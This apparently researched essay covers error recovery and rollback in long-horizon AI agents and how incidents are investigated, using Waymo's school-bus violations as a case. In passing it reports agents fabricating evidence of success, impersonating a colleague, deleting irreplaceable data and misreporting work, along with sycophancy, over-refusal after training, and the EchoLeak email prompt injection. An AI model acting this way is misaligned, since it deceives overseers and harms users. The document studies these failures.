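Missed errors matter more in long tasks. Suppose an agent has to take 100 steps, with an independent 1% chance of an error at each step, and any uncorrected error ruins the result. If the agent corrects none of its errors, its chance of success is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If it catches and repairs nine errors in ten, the chance of an uncorrected error at each step falls to 0.1%, and its chance of success rises to 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%.

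| Share of errors the agent catches and repairs | Chance of finishing 100 steps correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| 3 in 10 | 50% |
| Half | 61% |
| 9 in 10 | 90% |
| 99 in 100 | 99% |

Catching nine errors in ten does as much good as making a tenth as many.

In practice, an AI agent's errors are not independent. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,518 agent runs, nearly all with data on which steps were wrong. A coding agent's next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. For agents working at a computer terminal, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%.

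When errors cluster, the same number of errors falls in fewer runs. If the agent in the example erred on 1% of steps overall, and its errors clustered as strongly as those of the coding agents, it would complete 100 steps without an error about 54% of the time. Clustering also makes the first error the most useful to catch, because many of the later ones follow from it.

### What agents notice on long tasks

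The agents that Rahman and colleagues studied solved the task in 30.5% of runs after making their first mistake. In 38.5% of runs they never noticed the mistake, according to AI models that read the agents' written reasoning. Agents that did notice had usually received an error message. When nothing was visibly broken, they caught the mistake in about one run in seven.

Feedback from the task helped agents recover more than their own alertness did. Coding agents missed the first mistake in their reasoning in 76% of cases, yet they solved the task 72% of the time, because tests showed them when something was wrong and whether a repair had worked. Agents at a terminal usually noticed their mistake but had little feedback on whether a repair had worked, and they solved the task only 19% of the time.

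Warnings help only if the agent acts on them. In Zhao and colleagues' study of command-line agents, 71% of successful runs had recovered from at least one error, so errors alone did not distinguish successful runs from failed ones. Successful and failed runs received visible warnings about equally often (74% and 72%), but 92% of successful runs responded to at least one warning before it was too late, compared with 37% of failed runs.

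*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in most of those no agent acted on it. One agent assigned to verify a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. In 31% of runs, something flagged a problem, but no response fully removed the error. Typically the agents made a new plan based on the same false belief. Claude annotated the runs and no human checked its reliability, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

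In another reported case, an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. The agent renamed the account it was logged into "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent its remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

### Picking up after an error

Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-Recovery*, tested separately whether agents notice their mistakes and whether they can repair them. They collected 619 failed runs by six agents on long office-style tasks that spanned several applications, and located the step where each run went wrong. They then restored the computer to its state at that step, or up to 25 steps later, and had the same agent continue from there without telling it that anything had gone wrong. The test has 2,250 such starting points.

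Claude Opus 4.8 recognised the error most often, in at most 44.0% of cases, and no other agent reached 33%. GPT 5.5 finished the most tasks, but only 25.5% of them, even though one success in three attempts was enough. Skill at ordinary tasks was a poor predictor of whether an agent noticed its errors. Kimi-K3 solved 66.9% of a set of simpler tasks from a clean start, but noticed no more than 18.5% of its own errors.

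Agents finished the task only slightly more often when they recognised the error, in 15.6% of runs on average, compared with 12.2% when they did not. They often identified the problem but left the affected data as it was, or repaired only some of the consequences.

All of these starting points came from failed runs, so the test leaves out every error the agents caught and fixed without help. It therefore makes agents look worse at recovery than they are in ordinary use. Rasmussen made the same point about human incident reports.

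Training can help agents notice and recover from their mistakes. Hu and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, on 8,577 examples in which an agent makes an error, carries on for a while, and then finds and repairs it. The model's rate of noticing errors rose from 19.9% to 35.2%, while the same amount of training on error-free examples raised it only to 23.6%. The trained model also solved more tasks from a clean start, 24.5% compared with 9.2%. Full recovery remained rare. When the trained model resumed right after one of the original model's errors, it finished the task 4.7% of the time, up from 1.2%, and it never finished when it resumed 20 or more steps after the error.

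A separate model can monitor the agent, but current models struggle to spot trouble early. Zhao and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the beginning of a run and judge whether the run could still succeed. Its alarms were right 82% of the time, but even when it had the task's requirements, it caught only 28.8% of the runs that were past saving. Rahman and colleagues asked six leading models to find the first mistake in a completed run, and none found it in more than a third of cases. A much smaller model they trained for this did better. When they used it to choose the best of several attempts at each task, the success rate on one benchmark of command-line tasks rose from 81.8% to 90.2%.

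An agent's own report is a poor substitute for checking its work. In 26% of the failed runs that Zhao and colleagues studied, the agent claimed success and fabricated evidence for it, usually after the run had become unrecoverable.

### Repairing faster instead of failing less

Computer engineers had already considered what to do about operators who keep making errors. In *Recovery-Oriented Computing* (2002), David Patterson and colleagues at Berkeley and Stanford argued that hardware faults, software bugs and human errors are facts to cope with, and that designers should work on recovering from them quickly. They based the argument on the standard formula for the share of time that a system is working:

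availability = time between failures / (time between failures + repair time)

Suppose a server runs for 1,000 hours between failures and takes 10 hours to repair. Its availability is 1,000 / 1,010, or 99.0%. Halving the failure rate raises that to 99.5% (2,000 / 2,010), and so does halving the repair time (1,000 / 1,005). Repair time is also easier to study. An engineer can cause a failure on purpose and time the recovery, whereas finding out that a server fails once every three years takes many years or many servers.

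An agent's repair time includes the time it takes to notice the error, which is often the longer part. In Hu and colleagues' failed runs, a median of 17 steps passed before an error became evident. In 60% of the runs where an error became evident, the first evidence came at the last step. Zhao and colleagues found that successful recoveries took a median of five steps. The two studies used different tasks, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that detecting errors faster would save more time than repairing them faster.

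The availability formula counts only lost time, so it leaves out how much harm a failure does. An agent that spends ten seconds paying the wrong supplier may do far more harm than a server that is down for ten seconds.

Patterson's group also proposed a way to undo an operator's error, called rewind, repair and replay. The system returns to a checkpoint, which is a state saved before the error. The operator fixes the problem, and the system then repeats the legitimate work done since the checkpoint.

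### Rolling back an agent

An agent has to save both the state of its workplace, such as the files it has been editing, and its context, the running record of instructions, actions and results that the model reads before choosing each step. A rollback that restores only one of them leaves the agent with a record that doesn't match its workplace.

In *AgentRewind*, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a system that saves the agent's files and context before each of its decisions. A stuck agent can pick an earlier checkpoint and write itself a note about what went wrong. The system then restores the files and context from that checkpoint and adds the note. The researchers tested the system with GPT-5.4 on 82 long engineering tasks, then removed one part at a time.

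| What the system restores | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Nothing; the agent carries on from where it is | 62.2% |
| Files and context, with a note about the failed attempt | 87.8% |
| Files, with the note, but not context | 65.9% |
| Files and context, without the note | 51.2% |
| Context, with the note, but not files | 43.9% |

Two of the partial versions did worse than no rollback. If an agent's context is rolled back but its files are not, it works from outdated information about those files. An agent rolled back without a note about the failed attempt can repeat the same error because it has no record of trying.

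One task was to repair a software library and catalogue some test files, six of them damaged on purpose. The agent chose a wrong setting, and its catalogue program overwrote the damaged files with valid ones. An agent without rollback tried and failed to recreate the originals. An agent that restarted from scratch got the files back but lost its completed repairs each time, and failed in 26 attempts. The agent with AgentRewind returned to the moment just before it ran the catalogue program, kept its repairs, changed the setting and finished the task.

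The gain was smaller on an existing test, Terminal-Bench 2.0, where success rose from 78.7% to 83.1%. Zhuang and colleagues had built their own tasks around operations that are hard to undo, so rollback could help more on those. Each time the agent submitted its work, the test also helped it notice mistakes by reporting the first requirement it had not met.

Outside such tests, a person or a model has to decide when to go back and how far. Going back too early throws away good work, and going back too late leaves more to redo. In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a reviewing model inspects the run at intervals and whenever the agent asks. If it finds that the run has gone wrong, it looks for the latest checkpoint without the problem. The system then keeps general lessons from the abandoned attempt and drops claims that the rollback has made false. For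 example, an agent that opened a locked door and then went back should remember where the key was but not believe that the door is open. The method raised average success by up to 6.57 percentage points on three sets of long tasks.

Rollback can't help much when the agent was following a bad plan all along. Wang, Wen and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 of their 95 failed runs. In 56 others, the fault lay in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, so the restored agent would have repeated it. Both counts are judgements from reading the records, since nobody reran the agents. They suggest that the note in AgentRewind matters so much because an agent that returns to the same state without new information will probably act the same way.

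### Payments, emails and other one-way actions

AgentRewind can restore only the files in the agent's workspace. It cannot take back a message sent to another company's computer, and no rollback system fully can. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with long-lasting memory, found that only 27 of the 435 works it covered offered any form of rollback. Even fewer offered a way to undo an action that had taken effect outside the agent, such as a payment.

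This is a practical problem because agents take irreversible actions, sometimes in runs that complete the task. Rahman and colleagues' audit found 65 unsafe actions, 75% of them irreversible, in the runs they studied. In one case, an agent that had run out of disk space deleted the only copy of a long experiment and then finished its task, and the test scored the run as solved.

A rollback can add to the damage. *ACRFence* (2026) describes an agent that makes a bank transfer and then crashes while confirming the receipt. The software restores it to a checkpoint from before the transfer, so the agent has no record of having paid and pays again. Banks guard against duplicate payments by ignoring a second request with the same reference number. Ordinary software reuses the number when it repeats a request, but an agent writes the request afresh and may make up a new number, so the bank treats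 it as a new payment. The paper surveyed 12 widely used agent frameworks and found none that guaranteed an action would happen exactly once.

Replay in Patterson's sense avoids this by repeating recorded work, whereas an agent composes new work each time. One remedy is to have ordinary software, rather than the model, assign one reference number to each invoice and keep a list of completed payments that a rollback does not erase. *UndoBench* (2026), a test of how agents recover from faults, found that simply trying again is safe if the fault occurs before the outside system has changed.

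Databases have a more general solution in the transaction, a group of changes that either all take effect or all have no effect. Until the program commits the transaction, it can cancel all the changes. Agents can work similarly if their outgoing actions wait in a queue. According to *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), holding external actions back for checking before they ran reduced irreversible mistakes. For example, an accounts agent could queue the day's payments until 5 p.m. If a check at 3 p.m. finds that the agent has misread a supplier's invoices, the company can cancel the queued payments and won't have to ask for money back.

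A queue lengthens the recovery interval, as do the delays on sent emails and on Railway's deletions. It also slows the work down, and some actions can't wait. Once a payment has gone through, the only repair is a second action that makes up for it, such as a refund request. A correction sent after a mistaken email works less well, because the recipient has already read the original.

### When stopping is the recovery

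A self-driving car in traffic can't return to a checkpoint. The nearest equivalent is the minimal risk condition, in which the car comes to a stable stop. Stopping suits many kinds of failure because the car needn't diagnose the fault first, but it still has to choose where to stop. If it stops in a fast lane, it may be hit from behind. If it pulls over, it has to keep driving with whatever fault or confusion prompted the stop.

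A driverless car run by Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, made a crash worse by trying to pull over. On the night of 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the car's path. The car braked hard but ran over her before stopping. Its software wrongly classified the collision as an impact to the car's side, so it tried to pull out of traffic. It dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph, before stopping again with her underneath. These details come from an inquiry by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise commissioned and which was published in January 2024. Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed their software so that they would stay still after a crash of this kind.

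Clearing the lane is a sensible response to a minor collision, such as a scraped door. It was catastrophic here because the car was wrong about what it had hit, and nobody was aboard who could get out and look. Much of the wasted work by Zhao and colleagues' agents also went into repairing the wrong problem, but a coding agent that misdiagnoses a fault mostly loses time. After a collision, a car should need much stronger evidence to move than to stay where it is.

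Remote assistance is another way to recover, but as with any human check, the person can be wrong.

This happened in Austin at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, reconstructs the events:

1. A school bus stopped to pick up children on a road with two lanes each way. It flashed its red lights and extended its two stop arms.
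2. An empty Waymo coming the other way stopped, the first vehicle to do so.
3. Three cars passed the bus in the lane beside it.
4. The Waymo sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
5. Another car passed the bus.
6. A remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
7. The Waymo drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, and a car behind it followed.

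Nobody was hurt. The incident was one of more than 20 reported cases of Waymos passing stopped school buses in Austin that school year, and in November 2026 regulators were still examining whether a recall had fixed the problem, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

School Bus Fleet's headline, *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026), overstates the agency's findings. The NTSB reported the wrong answer but had not yet determined a probable cause. Its preliminary account does not explain why the assistant answered "No" or what the assistant could see. Stopping the inquiry at the assistant's error would follow the person approach.

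The car had detected the bus, stopped, and sent the key question to a remote person, whose one-word answer then overrode the car's own detection and stop. A check like this works as a layer of protection only if it can't cancel the layer before it.

Suppose the software wrongly judges a stopped bus safe to pass one time in 20, and a remote assistant does so one time in 100. If the car always follows the assistant's answer, it wrongly passes one bus in 100. If it moves only when both judge the way clear, and their errors are independent, it wrongly passes one in 2,000. Under this second rule the car sometimes waits when it could have gone, but on East Oltorf Street that morning the Waymo had no passenger to delay.

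## Does "fix the system, not the person" still hold when the operator can be retrained?

In January 2026, a Waymo car drove past a school bus on East Oltorf Street, even though the company had already changed its software to prevent this. Safety experts expect little from correcting a human driver, which is one reason the system approach concentrates on working conditions. But a company can update the driving software in every car within weeks, so the case against correcting the operator should be reconsidered.

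### Three reasons to distrust blame and retraining

One reason to fix the system rather than the person is that error is part of human nature, so training can only make it rarer. This is only partly true of software, because a developer can remove a particular bad habit completely. But useful habits can cause errors in software, as they do in people. Waymo's school-bus problem, for example, began with a useful feature that kept its cars from blocking buses.

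Another reason is that one person's lesson does not spread. A nurse who once confused two similar vials may never do so again, but the nurse on the next shift still can. A software repair can reach a whole fleet, but so can a faulty update, and other companies may still not learn from the repair. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman argues that a federal investigation is worthwhile even if Waymo repairs its own cars, because other companies can learn things from it that Waymo would otherwise have kept secret.

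Blame also makes people hide errors, and Reason argued that organisations need staff to report mishaps and near misses. A model has no job to lose, but *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites earlier research finding that penalising visible signs of misconduct can teach a model to hide them. The people who run the model can also be blamed, and a company facing fines and recalls has reason not to report errors.

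The argument about human nature is therefore weaker for software, and the argument about lessons mostly fails within a single fleet. On these grounds, retraining should work much better on a robotaxi than on a human driver. Waymo's attempts to stop its cars from illegally passing school buses are a good test, because the company made a specific repair and a school district was counting violations on camera.

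### Nineteen violations in Austin

In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus that is showing its stop signals, and stay stopped. The Austin school district has had cameras on all 519 of its buses since 2024. From the first day of classes on 19 August 2025 to 14 November, the cameras recorded Waymos illegally passing a bus 19 times, according to Hoodline's *Austin Schools Blast Waymo After 19 Robotaxis Blow Past Buses* (2025). In several of the videos, the car slows or stops, then drives on while the stop arm is still out.

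Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars are designed not to hold up priority vehicles, which include school buses. A software release dated 20 August, which most of the fleet received in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on to clear the road.

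Waymo's monitoring picked up the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then kept going. On the same day in Atlanta, a Waymo stopped for a bus and then drove around the front of it, close to children getting off. A media report of the Atlanta incident led NHTSA to open an investigation on 17 October. NHTSA judged in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) that similar earlier incidents were highly likely, partly because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

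By then Waymo's engineers were already analysing a rise in such events. On 30 October a company safety committee approved an urgent fix, outside the normal release schedule, which stopped the software from ranking "keep out of the way" above "stay still for a school bus". Waymo installed it in stages from 5 to 17 November. The fix reached every affected car within 18 days of the decision, far faster than anyone could retrain a city's drivers.

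Austin ISD complained in *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter dated 20 November, that five of the 19 violations came after Waymo's assurance on 5 November that updates were in place. In one, a Waymo passed a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law.

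Those five violations are weak evidence that the fix failed, because cars were still receiving it when the last one happened. A better reason to doubt the fix is that Waymo linked only 12 citations to the fault, so at least seven of the district's 19 violations either had another cause or had not been connected to this one by Waymo.

### After the fix

Waymo's safety board decided on 2 December to recall the 3,067 affected cars, all of which already had the new software. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, the company believed its cars now handled school buses better than human drivers, and it would not suspend service around schools.

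Also in early December, the district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers for a four-hour session. Waymo brought two cars, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, and described the session as collecting data on light patterns and conditions. "The unfortunate part is, after that, they had another two or three violations," said Kris Hafezizadeh, the district's head of transportation.

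FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* dates violations to 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January. The NTSB lists another on 14 January, involving a bus on a special-needs route. The Texas Tribune reported that the district had issued 25 tickets from August to early March, so six came after the 19 in the district's letter.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymos to examine whether the remedy in an earlier recall was adequate and what caused the later incidents. NHTSA said most of the incidents it counted happened after 17 November 2025, the date by which Waymo had installed the fix (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March".

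NHTSA's count and Waymo's statement are compatible if the later incidents came mostly in the winter, or if many of them never led to a citation. They are harder to reconcile with Austin's tickets, about three-quarters of which date from before the fix was complete. NHTSA must have left out some of the Austin tickets or included many incidents from elsewhere. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that the agency has kept the totals confidential, so outsiders cannot tell which. A query also does not mean the agency has found that the fix failed.

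Austin's numbers suggest that the fix improved the software but did not fully solve the problem. The district counted about 1.5 violations a week before the fix and six in the 15 weeks from then to early March, or about 0.4 a week, holidays included. If that lower rate had continued, Austin alone would have had about eight more violations in the roughly 20 school weeks between the end of March and early November, and the chance of seeing none would have been about one in 3,000. So if Waymo's statement is complete, and its cars were still meeting as many buses, something other than luck reduced violations after the winter. In that case, the repair Waymo called sufficient in December was not the last one needed.

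### What the 98% figure measures

The district contrasts Waymo's record with that of human drivers. Travis Pickford, assistant chief of the district's police, acknowledged to FOX 7 Austin that Waymo's 24 violations looked like "a small drop in the bucket" beside the more than 7,000 the district had issued. But about 98% of the people ticketed in the first semester did not get a second ticket. "The Waymos were not learning, and that was concerning to us," he told The Texas Tribune.

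The comparison is between individual drivers and a whole fleet. Suppose drivers learn nothing from a ticket, and each illegally passes one in every 500 stopped buses they meet. If each ticketed driver meets ten more stopped buses that semester, about 98% of them would still not reoffend (0.998¹⁰ ≈ 0.98).

If a robotaxi fleet meets 10,000 stopped buses in the same semester and also passes one in 500, the company gets about 20 tickets. The fleet looks like a repeat offender, even though it passes stopped buses at the same rate as everyone else.

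The 98% could still be evidence that people learn. A commuter who meets the same bus twice a day might meet it 100 more times that semester. If they passed it illegally one time in 500, they would have an 18% chance of a second ticket. If most ticketed drivers were in that position, a 2% repeat rate would mean that tickets work very well. Hafezizadeh says that illegal passes have fallen from 10,000 to 12,000 a year to a little over 7,000 since the cameras arrived, and credits a drop in repeat offenders. That supports Pickford, although the earlier totals predate the cameras and may not be comparable.

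A fair comparison would count violations per stopped bus encountered, for Waymos and for human drivers, on the same routes at the same hours. The cameras can supply the violation counts, since they record both kinds of driver in the same way, but not the number of encounters. On 3 December 2025, NHTSA told Waymo to state how many times each of its cars had met a stopped school bus (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025), but no such figure is public.

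Without it, the tickets can only show the break-even point. Waymo received 24 of about 7,000 violations, or one in 290, so it did better than human drivers only if Waymos made up more than one in 290 of the vehicles that met stopped buses in Austin. (The 7,000 may cover a longer period than the 24, which would raise the break-even share.) Koopman's rough estimate that Waymo was perhaps ten times worse than human drivers would require Waymos to be about one in 2,900 of those vehicles. Waymo, by contrast, thought its updated cars did better than people, and had looked at human rates before deciding on the recall.

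Comparing how well drivers and the fleet learn means measuring how far each one's violation rate falls after a correction, which is a ticket for a driver and a software update for the fleet. Tickets alone don't change how a Waymo drives, so the 19 that came before the update was finished are weak evidence about whether the fleet can learn. They are better evidence of how long the company took to act. As Pickford pointed out, Waymo was paying the tickets on time, so it knew about them.

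Treating the fleet as one driver does make sense when choosing a remedy. Koopman observes that a person with dozens of school-bus violations would probably have lost their licence, and suggests something like a points system for automated vehicles, in which repeated violations would force a company to stop operating in the conditions concerned. A district can ask one company to keep its vehicles off the road during school hours, which it couldn't ask of 7,000 separate drivers. The threshold would have to depend on how many school buses the fleet meets, because otherwise a company could reach it simply by growing.

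### Correcting the example and missing the class

Retraining fixes the cause that the developer found but leaves in place other causes that can lead to the same result. Waymo's November fix dealt with cars that passed a bus because their software judged that they were in its way. A car can also pass a bus because it doesn't recognise the signals. In December Waymo wanted to record light patterns, which suggests that its engineers had begun to suspect this. On 12 January, a remote assistant gave the wrong answer. The freeway recalls were similar. Waymo introduced new software in June, but by October more cars had driven into closed lanes.

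Human operators have an advantage here. A driver ticketed for passing a school bus can usually work out what the rule is for, and will then stop for any bus letting children off, whatever its lights look like. Koopman notes that a stop sign means something different on the side of a bus, or in a crossing guard's hand, than on a post. He expects driving software that learns all its behaviour from examples to have trouble with rare situations like these, where a special rule applies, though he does not claim that this was the cause in Austin.

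Suppose an AI agent deletes a database, and the developer responds by training it on 1,000 examples in which it refuses to delete databases. If none of the examples involve storage volumes, the agent may still delete one, as the agent at PocketOS did. The developer wanted to teach it not to destroy things that it cannot restore. The developer can only find out whether the examples taught that lesson by testing the agent on cases that look quite different.

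### Side effects

Changing one behaviour can change others. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. Ezell and colleagues quote the company's explanation that it had made several changes to take better account of user feedback, memory and newer data. Each "had looked beneficial individually", but together they may have made the model sycophantic. User feedback is a plausible cause, because people sometimes give good ratings to answers that agree with them rather than to correct ones.

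The cause was not obvious even to OpenAI, which could inspect everything about the model. Part of the difficulty is that changes can interact. A release with ten changes has 45 possible pairs, and testing each change by itself does not show how any pair works together. Waymo's fault also came from a combination. The rule about not blocking buses had been in the software for some time without causing this behaviour, and began to do harm only when the August release changed the predictions the rule relied on.

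Ezell and colleagues list other side effects of training. Rewarding a model for refusing malicious requests can make it refuse reasonable ones, and training it on a specialised task can make it forget things it knew. Some targeted edits to a model have lowered its scores on unrelated tests. A developer therefore has to retest everything a model can do after each change. Hospitals have little reason to do the same with nurses, because learning a new procedure rarely makes a nurse worse at an unrelated one.

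Retraining an AI operator can at least be undone, which is not possible with a person. OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic update within days and went back to the earlier version. But a rollback helps only after someone has noticed the side effect, and it also brings back any faults the update had fixed.

### How would anyone know that it worked?

Koopman asks how outsiders can be confident that a problem is really fixed when a company says it is. By his count, Waymo had already made two failed fixes for school buses when the NTSB opened its investigation in January 2026. His question is hard to answer when errors are rare.

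If each of the two cars in the four-hour parking lot session had met a stopped bus every two minutes, they would have had 240 encounters between them. Cars that still wrongly passed one bus in 500 would have had a 62% chance of getting through all 240 without an error (0.998²⁴⁰). The session may have been very useful for collecting data, but an error-free result would have been little evidence that the fix worked.

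A statistical rule of thumb is that after *n* trials with no errors, one can be about 95% confident that the true error rate is below 3/*n*. To show that a fleet passes fewer than one stopped bus in 5,000, a company needs 15,000 encounters without a violation. The imaginary fleet above, which meets 10,000 buses a semester, would need a semester and a half. Any violation during that time lengthens the wait, as does any software change that might affect how the cars behave around buses.

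Simulation can shorten the wait, because Waymo can replay its recorded encounters with school buses on each new version. But a replay covers only situations that a car has already met, and the August release shows that a new version can fail in ways the old recordings give no reason to look for. Koopman adds that if the violations were new that autumn, Waymo's millions of earlier miles did not predict them.

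Recalls are poorly suited to a product that changes this often, because they assume a defect and a lasting remedy, such as a new airbag. The software that Waymo had installed a year earlier had presumably been replaced several times by the time NHTSA opened its query. Ecoloauto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymo says it welcomes further discussion of how recalls should work for self-driving software that changes over time. That would suit the company, but regulators need an answer too, because whether the remedy was adequate depends on the software version.

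The strongest check in this case was Austin's cameras, which are independent of Waymo and its software and record every car that passes a bus, whoever or whatever is driving. In Atlanta, Koopman says, reports depend on somebody happening to see the car. A city without cameras might have had just as many violations and counted none, so "no citations" is better evidence in Austin than elsewhere.

### Retraining as a system fix

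Bellay and colleagues likened routine retraining to the person approach, but Ezell and colleagues classify training as a "system factor". In their framework, a developer's choice of data, feedback and learning method can predispose an agent to a class of incidents, and the agent's errors arise from these choices and from the conditions it works in.

Ezell and colleagues have the stronger argument, because a model's habits are a product of design in a way that a nurse's are not. The developer chose the training examples and the scores, and changing them is more like moving the levers in a cockpit than reprimanding the pilot. But Bellay and colleagues are right about developers who train away the single error that made the news without asking why training produced it or why testing missed it. Those developers repeat the main fault of the person approach. In Waymo's case, the system question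 is how a release that made cars drive past stopped school buses passed the company's checks in August.

Safeguards around the model are still needed even after good retraining. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a web page with hidden instructions that trick an agent into sending out private data. The developer can make the agent better at filtering its inputs, and can also block it from sites known to carry such text. If the filter misses something, the block may still stop it. Both retraining and outside safeguards are worth having because they are likely to fail for different reasons.

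The district's demand that Waymo stay off the roads during school hours was a safeguard of this kind. It depended only on the time of day, so it would have worked whether the cars were misjudging what the bus would do or misreading its lights. In the email *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), NHTSA asked Waymo on 24 November whether it had stopped driving during those hours or planned to. Atlanta's schools also asked Waymo to stay off the roads at those times, according to Education Week (2026). Koopman mentions that Waymo could have taken the milder step of putting safety drivers in the cars, or of using apps that track school buses to steer the cars away from them.

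Waymo had a reasonable argument for refusing to pause. The pause would have covered more than eight hours of every school day, and some passengers would have taken human-driven cars instead. People pass stopped buses too, as five other drivers did on East Oltorf Street that morning. If Waymo's cars had become better than people at stopping for buses, pausing them would have slightly increased the number of violations. But nobody outside the company could check in December whether they had, and the violations that followed are a reason to doubt it. Many robotaxis are also empty at any given moment, and parking an empty car puts no one into another vehicle.

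When its cars had trouble with floods and freeway work zones in 2026, Waymo restricted where they could drive while it worked on the software. For school buses, it relied on software changes alone. The pause the district had asked for would have kept the empty Waymo off East Oltorf Street on the morning of 12 January.

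## How are accidents investigated when the operator is a model?

An investigator could end the inquiry into the school bus incident on East Oltorf Street after finding the remote assistant's wrong answer. Aviation investigators have a method that discourages stopping there, and researchers have adapted such methods for AI agents. Investigators can also put a model in the same situation again with one detail changed, which they can't do with a pilot. But the quality of an investigation is limited by its records, which usually come from the company or the model itself.

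### From the unsafe act back to the organisation

The aviation method is the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which Shappell and Wiegmann set out in 2000. It turns Reason's Swiss cheese model into categories at four levels. If a cargo plane landed with its wheels up, for example, investigators would start with what the crew did, then look at each further level for whatever made those actions more likely.

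| Level | What it covers | The wheels-up landing |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe acts | The crew's errors and violations | The pilot skips the landing-gear line of the checklist. |
| Preconditions for unsafe acts | Fatigue, weather, poor communication | It is the pilot's fourth night flight in a row, and a radio call interrupts the checklist. |
| Unsafe supervision | Bad planning, known problems left alone | A scheduler pairs two pilots who are new to the aircraft. |
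| Organisational influences | Budgets, staffing, priorities | The airline has cut its reserve crews to save money. |

The pairing and the staff cuts are latent conditions, since both existed before the flight. Using the same categories for every accident also lets an airline look for patterns. If bad scheduling turns up in 12 of 40 accidents, the airline has a reason to change its rosters even if no single accident proves that they were at fault. HFACS only sorts causes, so investigators still need duty records, cockpit recordings and interviews to show that the pilot was tired.

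### Adapting the method to AI agents

Investigators can use HFACS to record that a pilot had poor training, but it has no category for how an AI operator was built. Ezell and colleagues add one in a framework that traces an agent's error back through three kinds of cause and lists the records an investigator needs to test each.

| Kind of cause | What it covers | Records that test it |
|---|---|---|
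| Cognitive errors | Failures to observe, understand, decide or act correctly | The agent's written reasoning, its responses and its actions |
| Contextual factors | The task, the tools and the information available | The user's request, the pages and emails the agent read, and each tool's version, permissions and errors |
| System factors | Training data and feedback, learning methods, the developer's standing instructions, and the ordinary code around the model (its "scaffolding") | The standing instructions, logs from the scaffolding, design documents and a log of changes |

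The researchers illustrate cognitive errors with an agent that is adding payments to a website. It might overlook existing payment code (observation) or not realise that subscribers need regular billing (understanding). It might build its own card form when a safer ready-made one is available (decision-making), or write code with no error handling (action). These labels describe visible flaws in what the agent did, and the researchers do not assume that it thinks as a person does.

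The framework is weaker than HFACS on organisational causes. Its list of causes includes a badly chosen reward, but not the deadline or commercial pressure that led a company to choose it. Anthropic's decision to release the version of Claude Mythos 5 that its staff found more usable would count as an organisational influence in HFACS, but it has no obvious place in this framework.

The necessary records may also be gone. When Ezell and colleagues published their paper in 2025, Anthropic kept users' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offered some customers agreements to keep none of their data. Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep full logs for a set period, and for longer when an agent does risky work such as handling money. Because logs contain private data, a public report would include only an edited version, and investigators could request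 the rest. Public databases of AI incidents rely on news stories and voluntary reports, so they rarely contain such records.

### Tracing a data leak

Ezell and colleagues apply the framework to EchoLeak, a flaw that security researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. An attacker could send an email containing hidden instructions, and Copilot would then disclose the recipient's private information without the recipient doing anything. Working back from the act gives the following:

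1. Cognitive error: Copilot may have mistaken the hidden instructions for a request from its user, or it may have recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. Its written reasoning would be the best evidence of which happened.
2. Contextual factor: The email was in a mailbox that Copilot could read. Investigators would need the email as Copilot received it, because public accounts say little about which emails trigger the leak.
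3. System factor: The scaffolding did not filter out the instructions on the way in, or stop the private data on the way out. Microsoft has not published enough about its design to explain why, so investigators would need its documents and change logs.

The remedy depends on the answer to the first step. If Copilot could not distinguish the email's instructions from the user's, its developers could label incoming mail as untrusted. If it could distinguish them and followed the email's anyway, a label would do little, and the developers would have to change the training or block the data from leaving. Microsoft fixed the flaw after the researchers reported it, but without these records outsiders cannot judge whether the fix covers every email of this kind or only the ones in the report.

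### Running the operator again

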